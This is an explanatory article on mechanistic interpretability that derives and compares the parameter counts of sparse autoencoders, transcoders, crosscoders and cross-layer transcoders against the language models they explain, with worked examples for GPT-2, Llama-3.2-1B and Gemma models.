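# Parameter counts of sparse dictionaries and replacement models compared with the networks they explain

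## What sparse dictionaries are and why their size raises a question

A sparse dictionary is a neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of another network as a sum of a few units from a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, train these dictionaries because the units often correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or a citation in a scientific paper. The family includes sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. Many of them have more learned parameters than the network they are used to study. People usually expect an explanation to be shorter than the thing it explains, so the size of these dictionaries raises the question of what, if anything, they make shorter.

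### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this vector changes through the layers as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The length of the vector, called the model width, d, is the same at every layer and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

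A layer has two parts. Attention takes information from the stream at one token's position and adds it to the stream at another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, passes each value through a nonlinear function, multiplies the resulting vector by a second matrix, and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

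The entries of these matrices are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The numbers in the stream and in the neurons are activations, which are computed anew for every token. Parameters and activations are easy to confuse when discussing how big a network's insides are, so it is important to keep them separate.

### Superposition

Neurons are hard to use as units for explaining a language model because most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes. The limited size of the residual stream creates pressure toward superposition. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream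 has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the stream has to carry the results of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions, where the colours must share because there are too few axes for each to have its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to share dimensions in this way. They trained networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,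 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The price is interference. Because the five directions overlap, one feature's presence looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. A nonlinear step can filter out faint traces as long as few features are present together, which is why rarity matters so much. Wide vectors also make the bargain better, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. (Computing with features is more demanding than storing them, and has tighter limits.)

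From this, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, researchers would like to recover the larger network. Elhage and colleagues added that it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real ones, and polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also look polysemantic when features are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. Still, superposition is the working assumption behind sparse dictionaries, and it explains their width. If a layer carries more features than it has dimensions, a method with only as many units as dimensions cannot give each feature its own unit.

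### A wide middle that is mostly silent

An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its own input, and it is useful because of the middle layer the copy has to pass through. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the classic use, this layer is much narrower than the input. Training then compresses the input into a small set of numbers from which it can be approximately rebuilt.

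A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a middle layer that can be far wider than its input, but nearly all of the layer's units, called latents, are zero on any one token. This design assumes that a body of text may involve an enormous number of concepts while a single sentence involves very few. The encoder computes the latents' values as z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is the activation vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results.

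For example, suppose the stream is four numbers wide, the dictionary has ten latents, and the activation vector at the token "Paris" is (1.2, 2.3, 0.5, 0.7). Seven latents are zero, and the other three rebuild the vector as follows.

| Active latent | Value | Direction | Value × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (capital cities) | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| 5 (things French) | 1.0 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |
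| 9 (start of a sentence) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| Sum | | | (1.2, 2.2, 0.5, 0.8) |

The sum differs from the original by 0.1 in two places. Training reduces this error while limiting the number of active latents, either through a penalty or by keeping only the largest few values. The average number of latents active per token is called L0.

The labels in brackets are a person's guesses and may be wrong. Some researchers call latents "features", but a latent is a unit that training produced, while a feature is something the original network is supposed to represent, and the two may not match. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests of quality. They also stress that the researcher chooses the number of latents, so a dictionary's width does not show how many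 features the network has.

### From describing activity to replacing a layer

An SAE describes what the stream contains at one place, but not how an MLP layer computes its output from its input. In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), a latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer helps activate another latent just after it. A researcher can establish this link for a given sentence, but it runs through all the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so it may be different or absent in another sentence.

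Their remedy, the transcoder, is built like an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. It is in effect a wider substitute for the MLP, with most of its latents inactive on any given token. The direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one then splits into two factors. The first is the earlier latent's value on the current token. The second is the match between the direction the earlier latent writes and the direction the later latent reads, a fixed number that can be computed from the dictionary's parameters. This number describes the transcoder, and it describes the network only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

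Dictionaries trained separately on each layer relearn features that persist in the residual stream across layers. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third and all three persist. SAEs on every layer would need thirteen latents to represent them, while a crosscoder, whose latents can each cover several layers, would ideally need three. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also shares latents across layers, but uses them to predict MLP outputs. Each CLT latent reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so it has one reading direction and a separate writing direction for each of those layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler causal account given by cross-layer latents probably differs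 from the one in the underlying model.

Once every MLP layer has a substitute, the network can be run with the substitutes in place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers and replaces the MLP outputs with the dictionary's predictions. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model built from the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were limited to cases where the original was right but not very confident.

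That leaves a sizeable gap, and errors can accumulate from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run and adds back whatever the dictionary missed. These corrections make its outputs match the original's exactly, but the match does not guarantee that both models reach those outputs by the same mechanism. They then use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced other latents and the output on that prompt.

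### Description length and the two-part code

Calling one thing a shorter account of another requires a measure of length. The usual choice is description length, the number of bits needed to send a description to someone who must rebuild the original from it. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) starts from the insight that any regularity in data allows a shorter description. A one-line program can print a string of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly contain the whole sequence.

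Most data lie somewhere between, and a two-part code describes them by giving a rule and then the data encoded with the help of that rule. Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to fall. The sender replaces the raw table with the coefficients of Newton's formula, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. An elaborate rule can cut the second term to almost nothing and still make the total longer than a simpler rule would, because the rule itself has to be sent.

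A sparse dictionary fits this scheme fairly well. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes sending a network's activations to a friend, with some tolerance for error. The decoder is sent only once. After that, each activation vector needs only a short code, which in the "Paris" example would be the indices and values of the three active latents. The combined length of the codes grows with the amount of data while the decoder stays the same size, so with enough data the codes make up most of the total.

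Not everyone counts the decoder as part of the message. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that sender and receiver agreed on all the SAE's parameters beforehand, and count only the code for each activation. This is a legitimate set-up in information theory, but the choice of what to count is decisive. A decoder that both sides already have adds nothing to the message, whatever its size, while the length of a huge decoder that has to be sent can be offset only by savings over a great many activations.

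A parameter also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note that a network's true complexity can be much smaller than a naive parameter count suggests, since methods such as storing the weights at lower precision often shrink networks a great deal.

### The puzzle, and four things a dictionary might compress

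In *Sparsify: A Mechanistic Interpretability Research Agenda*, Lee Sharkey remarks that anyone who asked for an explanation of a network and got a list of its weights would feel pretty dissatisfied. He wants descriptions that are both accurate and short, and he proposes SAEs as the best available way to get them. A commenter on the agenda did not see how SAEs make the description shorter. He granted that fewer latents are active at a time, but objected that there are more of them and the reconstruction is worse. Anyone willing to accept worse performance, he argued, could get a shorter description by training a smaller network. Another commenter doubted that any method could produce a full explanation of a network's behaviour that was much smaller than the network.

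Occam's razor does not resolve this by itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) states that, of two decompositions that capture a network equally well, the one with fewer objects is better, provided the objects use a similar amount of computational machinery. A neuron and a CLT latent with a dozen writing directions do not obviously meet that condition. More importantly, a claim that a dictionary makes something shorter has to specify what it shortens. It could be any of at least four things, and people who disagree about this do not always have the same one in mind.

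The weights are the most literal candidate for what is being compressed. Compressing them means finding a smaller description from which one can rebuild the network, or a part such as its MLP layers, for any input. Transcoders fit this comparison because they approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. SAEs fit it much less well because they decompose activations, which the network's mechanisms produce. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats SAEs as lossy compression of a dataset of activations, and instead proposes splitting the network's parameters into components to get a short description of its mechanisms.

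If a dictionary is meant to describe the activations compactly, the test is whether the codes for some number of tokens take less space than the raw vectors for the same tokens, with or without counting the decoder. The size of the network doesn't affect the result, so a dictionary could pass even if it is larger than the network, or fail even if it is smaller.

A third thing to explain is the model's computation on a single prompt, which matters to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer. The explanation is then the attribution graph, which omits latents that were inactive on that prompt. Those latents still have some relevance, because the reader needs the dictionary, and a label for each active latent, to understand the graph.

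Sharkey told the commenters that the thing to be described is the network's behaviour over a whole dataset. He argued that if a network computes in superposition, it uses the same weights for different computations on different inputs, so the description must cover the pair "(network, dataset)", which is much larger than the network. A description of the pair could then be larger than the network and still be a compression. Giving every data point its own latent would not achieve this, because the description would grow in proportion to the dataset. To compress the pair, the description has to reuse parts in new combinations. When a commenter objected that a training set is only some constant factor larger than the network, Sharkey replied that he meant every interaction of every data point with every weight, so the two sizes multiply. He admitted that he had no good formal definition of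 such a description. Another participant suggested defining it as a formal proof about how the network behaves on the data, whose length can be measured.

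## How to count the parameters of a dictionary

Researchers usually state the size of a dictionary as a number of latents. The number of parameters also depends on the model width and, for dictionaries that cover several layers, on how many layers each latent writes to. Readers can calculate this number from the shapes of the dictionary's matrices.

### One dictionary at one place

An SAE with M latents has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, each with one direction of d numbers per latent, for a total of 2Md parameters. The encoder also has one bias per latent, and the decoder has d biases. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models that use JumpReLU, which sets a latent's value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. With these M thresholds, such a dictionary has 2Md + 2M + d parameters.

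The ten-latent dictionary in the "Paris" example, with a width of four and no thresholds, has 2 × 10 × 4 = 80 matrix parameters and 14 biases. In dictionaries of a useful size, the matrices contain nearly all the parameters. Gemma 2 2B, an earlier Google model, has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, according to *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*. A transcoder with 16,384 latents for one of those layers has 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 = 75,497,472 matrix parameters. The biases and thresholds add 35,072, less than 0.05%, so leaving them out barely changes the count.

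Transcoders have the same formula as SAEs because an MLP layer's input and output both have d numbers. If an SAE trained outside the residual stream reads a vector of a different length, that length replaces d. The encoder and decoder parameters both count, even when they start with the same values. McDougall and colleagues initialise each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, but the two then change independently during training.

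A skip transcoder adds a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output, so that the latents do not have to account for the linear part of the layer's behaviour. This matrix has d² parameters, or 5,308,416 for Gemma 2 2B, which adds 7% to the transcoder above. As a fraction of 2Md, the addition is 1/(2E), where E is the expansion factor, so it adds proportionally less to a wider dictionary.

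### Dictionaries that cover several layers

Separate transcoders on each of L layers, with M latents each, have 2LMd parameters. A CLT with the same number of latents has equally large encoders, LMd in total, because each latent still reads at one layer. Its decoders are larger because each latent writes to its own layer and every later one. Latents at the first layer need L decoder matrices, those at the second need L − 1, and those at the last need one. That makes L(L + 1)/2 matrices, so the decoders have MdL(L + 1)/2 parameters. Adding the encoders gives MdL(L + 3)/2, which is (L + 3)/4 times as many as in the per-layer transcoders.

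Ameisen and colleagues give a rougher version of this, in which a CLT has the same number of encoder parameters as per-layer transcoders of the same width and about L/2 times as many decoder parameters. The ratio for the whole dictionary is lower than the ratio for the decoders because half of the per-layer transcoders' parameters are in the encoders, which are the same size in both designs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by several interpretability groups, provides some independent support. It compares the two designs on GPT-2 at roughly equal parameter counts, with a width of 131,072 for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs. These widths differ by a factor of 4, and the formula gives 3.75 for GPT-2's 12 layers.

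Counting per latent can be easier. In a CLT that replaces L MLP layers, a latent at layer ℓ has one reading direction and L − ℓ + 1 writing directions. If every layer has the same number of latents, the average latent has (L + 3)/2 directions, so a CLT with F latents has Fd(L + 3)/2 parameters. L may be smaller than the network's number of layers. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLTs have 17 layers and an average of ten directions per latent. Their largest CLT for this model has 10 million latents, and so about 100 million × d parameters.

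The smallest CLT covers two layers. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one for a chess-playing transformer, with an encoder for each layer and decoders within and between the layers. If its latents write only forwards, as in other CLTs, it has two encoder matrices and three decoder matrices. Two separate transcoders would have four matrices in total, so the ratio is 5/4, which matches (L + 3)/4 for L = 2.

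A crosscoder's parameter count depends on its design. In the basic design described by Lindsey and colleagues, every latent reads from and writes to all K of the layers covered. A crosscoder with M latents in total then has 2KMd parameters, the same as K separate SAEs with M latents *each*. In a design they call weakly causal, each latent reads at one layer and writes to that layer and the later ones covered, so the CLT formula applies with K in place of L. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders of this kind on four layers of each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through. With M latents per layer, these have 4 encoder matrices and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 decoder matrices, or 14Md parameters. The distance between the layers doesn't affect the count.

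| Dictionary | Encoders | Decoders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder | Md | Md | 2Md |
| Per-layer transcoders, L layers | LMd | LMd | 2LMd |
| CLT, L layers | LMd | MdL(L + 1)/2 | MdL(L + 3)/2 |
| Basic crosscoder, K layers | KMd | KMd | 2KMd |
| Weakly causal crosscoder, K layers | KMd | MdK(K + 1)/2 | MdK(K + 3)/2 |

M is the number of latents per layer, except in the basic crosscoder, where it is the total. Each layer with a skip connection has d² additional parameters.

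### Two worked examples

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and reports the settings used for two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Both CLTs have an expansion factor of 32, so the model width is the number of latents per layer divided by 32. The rest of this table is calculated from those settings and the number of layers.

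| Step | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer, M | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Model width, d = M/32 | 768 | 2,048 |
| Layers, L | 12 | 16 |
| Parameters in one matrix, Md | 18,874,368 | 134,217,728 |
| Encoder matrices, L | 12 | 16 |
| Decoder matrices, L(L + 1)/2 | 78 | 136 |
| Encoder parameters | 226,492,416 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Decoder parameters | 1,472,200,704 | 18,253,611,008 |
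| Total | 1,698,693,120 | 20,401,094,656 |

The totals are about 1.70 billion and 20.4 billion. Biases and thresholds would add 0.6 million and 2.1 million.

Draye and colleagues' own formula gives lower numbers, 1.47 billion and 18.3 billion. It includes decoders from each layer to later layers but omits those from a layer to itself, probably by mistake. Without same-layer decoders, no latent could contribute to the output of the first MLP, and Ameisen and colleagues, whose design the library implements, include them in their equations. Draye and colleagues also give a figure of 27.4 billion parameters for Llama-3.2-1B, but that is for an expansion factor of 48, and the CLT they trained has an expansion factor of 32.

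Depth accounts for much of the gap between the two CLTs, but the size of each matrix accounts for more. The Llama CLT has 152 matrices and the GPT-2 CLT has 90, while one Llama matrix is about seven times as large as one GPT-2 matrix. At a fixed expansion factor, the size of a matrix grows with the square of the model width, and the number of matrices grows roughly with the square of the depth.

### A check against training costs

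Ameisen and colleagues do not publish parameter counts for their CLTs, but they estimate the compute needed to train CLTs on two Gemma 2 models, measured in FLOPs (individual additions and multiplications). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Dividing the estimated FLOPs by six times the number of training tokens therefore gives an implied parameter count.

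| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in total, F | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Estimated FLOPs | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Implied parameters, FLOPs/(6 × tokens) | 63 billion | 383 billion |
| Layers, L | 26 | 42 |
| Model width, d | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Direct count, Fd(L + 3)/2 | 67 billion | 403 billion |

The implied counts are about 5% below the direct ones, which is close for figures rounded this much. The alternatives fit far worse. If 2 million were the number of latents per layer, the CLT for the smaller model would have 1.7 trillion parameters. If each latent wrote only to its own layer, that CLT would have 9 billion.

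The compute figures are estimates for hypothetical training runs, so Ameisen and colleagues may well have calculated them by multiplying a parameter count by six. In that case, the agreement shows that they count CLT parameters in the same way, but it is not a measurement. The check is also too coarse to settle whether to include same-layer decoders, since leaving them out gives 62 billion and 385 billion parameters, slightly closer to the implied figures.

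The method also works only if training uses every parameter on every token. Ameisen and colleagues trained that way, but noted that code that skips inactive latents could cut a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to L/2. For a run that used such code, the same division would give far too few parameters.

### Where counts go wrong

The most common mistake is to confuse the number of latents per layer with the total. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a library for drawing attribution graphs, describe a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2.5 million latents. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page, where people can browse dictionaries for the model, lists a CLT labelled "98k". These appear to be the same dictionary, since 98,000 × 26 layers is about 2.5 million. This dictionary has about 85 billion parameters. Mistaking 98,000 for the total would give 3.3 billion, and mistaking 2.5 million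 for the number per layer would give 2.2 trillion. The table of dictionaries from McDougall and colleagues lists CLT widths of 256k and 512k without specifying whether they are per layer or in total.

Another error is to apply the SAE formula to a CLT, which counts only two directions per latent. For the Llama CLT, this gives 4.3 billion parameters, about a fifth of the real count, and the error grows with depth.

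Adding up the parameters in a published collection can overstate the size of a dictionary, because researchers train many versions and release them together. In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, the folder for one layer of Gemma 2 2B takes up 1.51 gigabytes. A transcoder with 16,384 latents takes up 0.30 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so the folder is about the size of five. For another layer, Google offers transcoders of the same width with average L0 values of 95, 176 and 329. Each is a complete dictionary, and researchers would normally use only one in an analysis.

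The newer release is even larger. For every layer of every Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues provide 12 SAEs, covering three sites, two widths and two levels of sparsity. They also provide 8 transcoders, covering two widths and two levels of sparsity, with and without a skip connection. All 20 have a second version for the chat-tuned model, and some layers have many more. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement gives a total of over 1 trillion parameters trained. That total covers the whole collection, across five model sizes, so dividing it by the size of one model would be meaningless.

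Memory use can also be a misleading measure of parameter count. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues store each dictionary parameter in 16 bits, but found that Adam, the usual training algorithm, needs 32 bits for each extra number it keeps. Standard Adam keeps two of these numbers per parameter, so storage takes two bytes per parameter and training takes ten. At that precision, the Llama CLT would take up 41 gigabytes on disk and 204 gigabytes in training, excluding activations and gradients.

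### Stored parameters and active parameters

Very few of a dictionary's latents are active on any one token, and the computer can skip the writing directions of the inactive ones, so the decoder's effective size is small. The Llama CLT had an average L0 of 22.5 at the end of training. If that is the total across all layers, and the active latents are spread evenly over them, a token uses about 22.5 × 8.5 × 2,048 ≈ 0.4 million of the 18.3 billion decoder parameters. If it is the average for one layer, a token uses about 6.3 million. Both figures are less than 0.04% of the decoder.

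The number of layers covered matters for L0 too. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) contrasts two ways of fixing L0 in a CLT. One selects the same number of latents in every layer, and the other sets a single budget for the whole network, which is divided among the layers during training. An L0 of 20 means 20 active latents per layer in the first case and 20 across all layers in the second.

Unlike the decoder, the encoder of an ordinary dictionary uses all its parameters on every token, because finding the active latents means comparing the stream with every latent's reading direction. The Llama CLT therefore uses all 2.1 billion of its encoder parameters on each token, hundreds of times as many as it uses in the decoder. A figure for "active parameters" that leaves out the encoder omits the computation needed to find the active latents and covers only the rebuilding of the activations from them.

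Skipping inactive latents saves time without making the dictionary smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that it makes training steps 2.9 times as fast. McDougall and colleagues report that with it, the computation needed to train multi-layer dictionaries grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of with its square. The number of stored parameters still grows with the square, so they had to split the decoders across many devices. The memory a tool uses is also a poor guide to the size of its dictionary. Hanna and colleagues note that transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, but their library uses about as much working memory as the model alone because it keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

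### What the receiver of an explanation needs

The receiver of a two-part code rebuilds the activations using only the latents' values and the decoder. Only the analyst needs the encoder, to compute the latents' values from the original activations.

Leaving out the encoder halves the count for an SAE, from 2Md to Md. For a CLT, it makes little difference because the encoders are only 2/(L + 3) of the total. The GPT-2 CLT goes from 1.70 billion parameters to 1.47 billion, and the Llama CLT from 20.4 billion to 18.3 billion. (These happen to be the totals from the formula in *CLT-Forge*, because a CLT has as many encoder matrices as same-layer decoder matrices.)

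A skip transcoder's output depends on the MLP's input as well as on the latents, so a receiver cannot rebuild it from the latents' values and the decoder alone. The receiver would also need the skip matrix and the input vector, which adds d numbers for each token and removes most of the benefit of a short code.

Whether to count the encoder also depends on what the explanation is for. Running the replacement model on new text requires the encoder to compute the latents' values, so a dictionary meant to stand in for the network's MLP layers should be counted at its full 20.4 billion parameters. If the dictionary only has to describe a fixed set of activations, those values can be supplied with it, and the 18.3 billion parameters outside the encoder are enough.

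## What to compare the count with, and the ratios that result

The size ratio depends on what the parameter count is compared with. The Llama CLT has 20.4 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the MLP layers it replaces and about 17 times as many as the whole network.

### Four denominators

The expansion factor, E, is the number of latents at one layer divided by the model width. It gives the number of dictionary units per activation dimension, which helps in judging whether a dictionary has room for features in superposition. However, two dictionaries with the same E can have very different numbers of parameters.

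For the parameter count of a transcoder or CLT, the closest comparison is the count for the MLP layers it replaces. The ratio of the two counts shows whether the replacement is larger than the original. SAEs have no such ratio because they describe activations without replacing the parts that compute them.

The non-embedding parameters are those in the attention and MLP layers. They exclude the embedding table, which holds each token's starting vector. Their count is a suitable denominator for claims about the network's computation as a whole.

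People who call a dictionary "bigger than the model" usually mean the whole model, which is the right comparison for questions about storage. A replacement model must be counted separately because it keeps the attention layers and the embedding table. For GPT-2, replacing the 57 million MLP parameters with the CLT's 1,699 million raises the total from 124 million to 1,766 million, which is 14 times the original.

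### The ratios for a standard block

In the original transformer design, the attention part of each layer has four d × d matrices, for a total of 4d² parameters. The MLP has 4d neurons, so each of its two matrices has 4d² parameters. A layer, or block, therefore has 12d² parameters, ignoring biases.

An SAE with M = Ed latents has 2Md = 2Ed² parameters. With one SAE per layer, the ratio of SAE parameters to the network's non-embedding parameters is 2Ed²/12d² = E/6, so the two are the same size at E = 6. The ratio of a transcoder's parameters to those of the MLP it replaces is 2Ed²/8d² = E/4. These two are the same size at E = 4 because each MLP neuron, like each latent, has one reading direction and one writing direction.

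A CLT has MdL(L + 3)/2 parameters, which equals Ed²L(L + 3)/2 with M = Ed. Dividing by the network's 12Ld² parameters gives a ratio of E(L + 3)/24. For the GPT-2 CLT, with E = 32 and L = 12, the ratio is 32 × 15/24 = 20.

Depth cancels out of the ratio for SAEs but not for CLTs. A CLT has as many parameters as the non-embedding network when E = 24/(L + 3), which is 1.6 for 12 layers and about 0.4 for 62. To be smaller than a deep network, a CLT would need fewer latents per layer than the stream has dimensions. That would leave few latents for the extra features that networks are thought to represent in superposition.

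### Gated MLPs and large embedding tables

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. A gated MLP has three matrices, called gate, up and down (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*), so with m neurons it has 3md parameters. The ratio of a transcoder to such an MLP is 2M/(3m), whatever the model width, and the ratio of a CLT to all the MLPs it replaces is M(L + 3)/(6m).

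Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 gated neurons per layer, four times its width d, so each MLP layer has 12d² parameters, as many as an entire standard block. Each attention layer has only 2.5d² because several attention heads share some of their matrices. The total is 14.5d² per layer, or 973 million parameters for 16 layers. The CLT is 21 times that size, whereas the formula for standard blocks would give a ratio of 25.

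Including the embedding table in the model's parameter count has the opposite effect, making a dictionary look smaller by comparison. The effect is strongest in small models with large vocabularies. Gemma 3 270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and a width of 640, so its table has 168 million parameters, while its 18 layers have about 100 million in total. A dictionary's ratio to the layers is therefore about 2.7 times its ratio to the whole model. In Gemma 3 27B, the table is only about 5% of the model, so including it hardly changes the ratio.

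The MLP's own neurons can also serve as a competing explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the MLP as a narrow transcoder by keeping only the most active neurons on each token, and trained one d × d matrix to correct its output. On Gemma 3 4B, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. With the extra matrix, the neuron-based version is 1.08 times the size of the MLP, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents for the same layer is 17 times the size. Using the larger dictionary therefore requires a reason beyond matching the model's predictions. One possible reason is that transcoder latents represent finer concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, they found matching transcoder latents for about three quarters of the phrases and matching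 neurons for almost none.

### From Gemma Scope to Gemma Scope 2

Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The narrowest residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents each, and a full set for its 26 layers has 1.96 billion parameters. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 2.61 billion parameters for the model itself, so the set is 0.75 times the model's size. The next-widest full set, with 65,536 latents per layer, is three times the model's size.

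Google covered the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model much more thinly, with SAEs of 131,072 latents on three of its 46 layers. At a width of 4,608, they have 3.6 billion parameters in total. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, extended full coverage to a model of about the same size. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the calculation for one residual-stream SAE per layer is

2 × 262,144 × 5,376 × 62 ≈ 175 billion parameters,

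or 6.5 times the whole model. The widest SAEs in the release have 1,048,576 latents, and one of these on a single layer of the same model has 11.3 billion parameters.

The release also includes dictionaries smaller than the parts they replace. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders with skip connections for attribution graphs, and suggests the 16,384-latent versions where wider ones would require too much computation. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 21,504 gated neurons per layer, a 16,384-latent transcoder has 205 million parameters, including its skip matrix, against 347 million for the MLP. A replacement model built from these transcoders would have about 18 billion parameters, two thirds as many as the original. In Gemma 3 270M, which has only 2,048 neurons per layer, a 16,384-latent transcoder is more than five times as large as the MLP, even without the skip matrix.

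### Are the CLT widths totals?

McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The stated widths, 256k and 512k, could be totals across all layers or widths per layer. If they are per layer, the parameter count is 18 times larger for the 270M model and 26 times larger for the 1B model than if they are totals.

The training method suggests that the widths are totals across layers. McDougall and colleagues start each multi-layer dictionary from the weights of trained single-layer ones, taking the first N latents from each layer and skipping near-duplicates. Their widest single-layer transcoders have 262,144 latents, too few to supply 524,288 at every layer. However, neither width divides evenly by 18 or 26, which fits less well with this reading. If the widths are totals, either the labels are rounded or the layers have slightly different numbers of latents.

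If the labels on the wider CLTs give total latents across all layers, the CLT for the 270M model has 3.5 billion parameters, 13 times as many as the network, and the CLT for the 1B model has 8.8 billion, 8.8 times as many. If the labels meant latents per layer, they would have 63 billion and 228 billion parameters, each more than 200 times as many as the network. The lower figures are much more plausible, but they rest on an inference about what the labels mean.

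### Why a release total is not the size of an explanation

The figure of "over 1 trillion" parameters for Gemma Scope 2 is a loose lower bound. For Gemma 3 27B alone, the release includes full sets of 262,144-latent SAEs for the residual stream and for the MLP outputs, and full sets of transcoders with and without skip connections. Each comes at two levels of sparsity, which makes eight sets of about 175 billion parameters each, or 1.4 trillion in total. This total excludes the attention SAEs, the narrower dictionaries, the versions for the chat model and the other four model sizes.

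These sets are mostly alternatives to one another, like the transcoder versions for Gemma 2 2B, so publishing more of them does not make any one explanation larger.

McDougall and colleagues also report storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce the release. At four bytes per parameter, 1.4 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, about 1/20,000 of that. Most of the rest was probably activations saved for training. For the Llama CLT, Draye and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes of activations, before compression, to train a dictionary that takes up 41 gigabytes, a ratio of about 500 to 1.

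### Other open dictionaries

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses open CLTs to test whether small models plan their rhymes. It lists CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, and one with 524,000 for Llama 3.2 1B. These must be totals, since 26 layers of 16,384 latents make about 426,000. For two Qwen3 models, it instead lists CLTs with 16,000 or 20,000 latents *per layer*. The 20,000-latent versions come from bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*. A CLT with 20,000 latents per layer has 560,000 across 28 layers, so comparing the listed numbers directly would make the Qwen3 dictionaries seem far smaller than they are.

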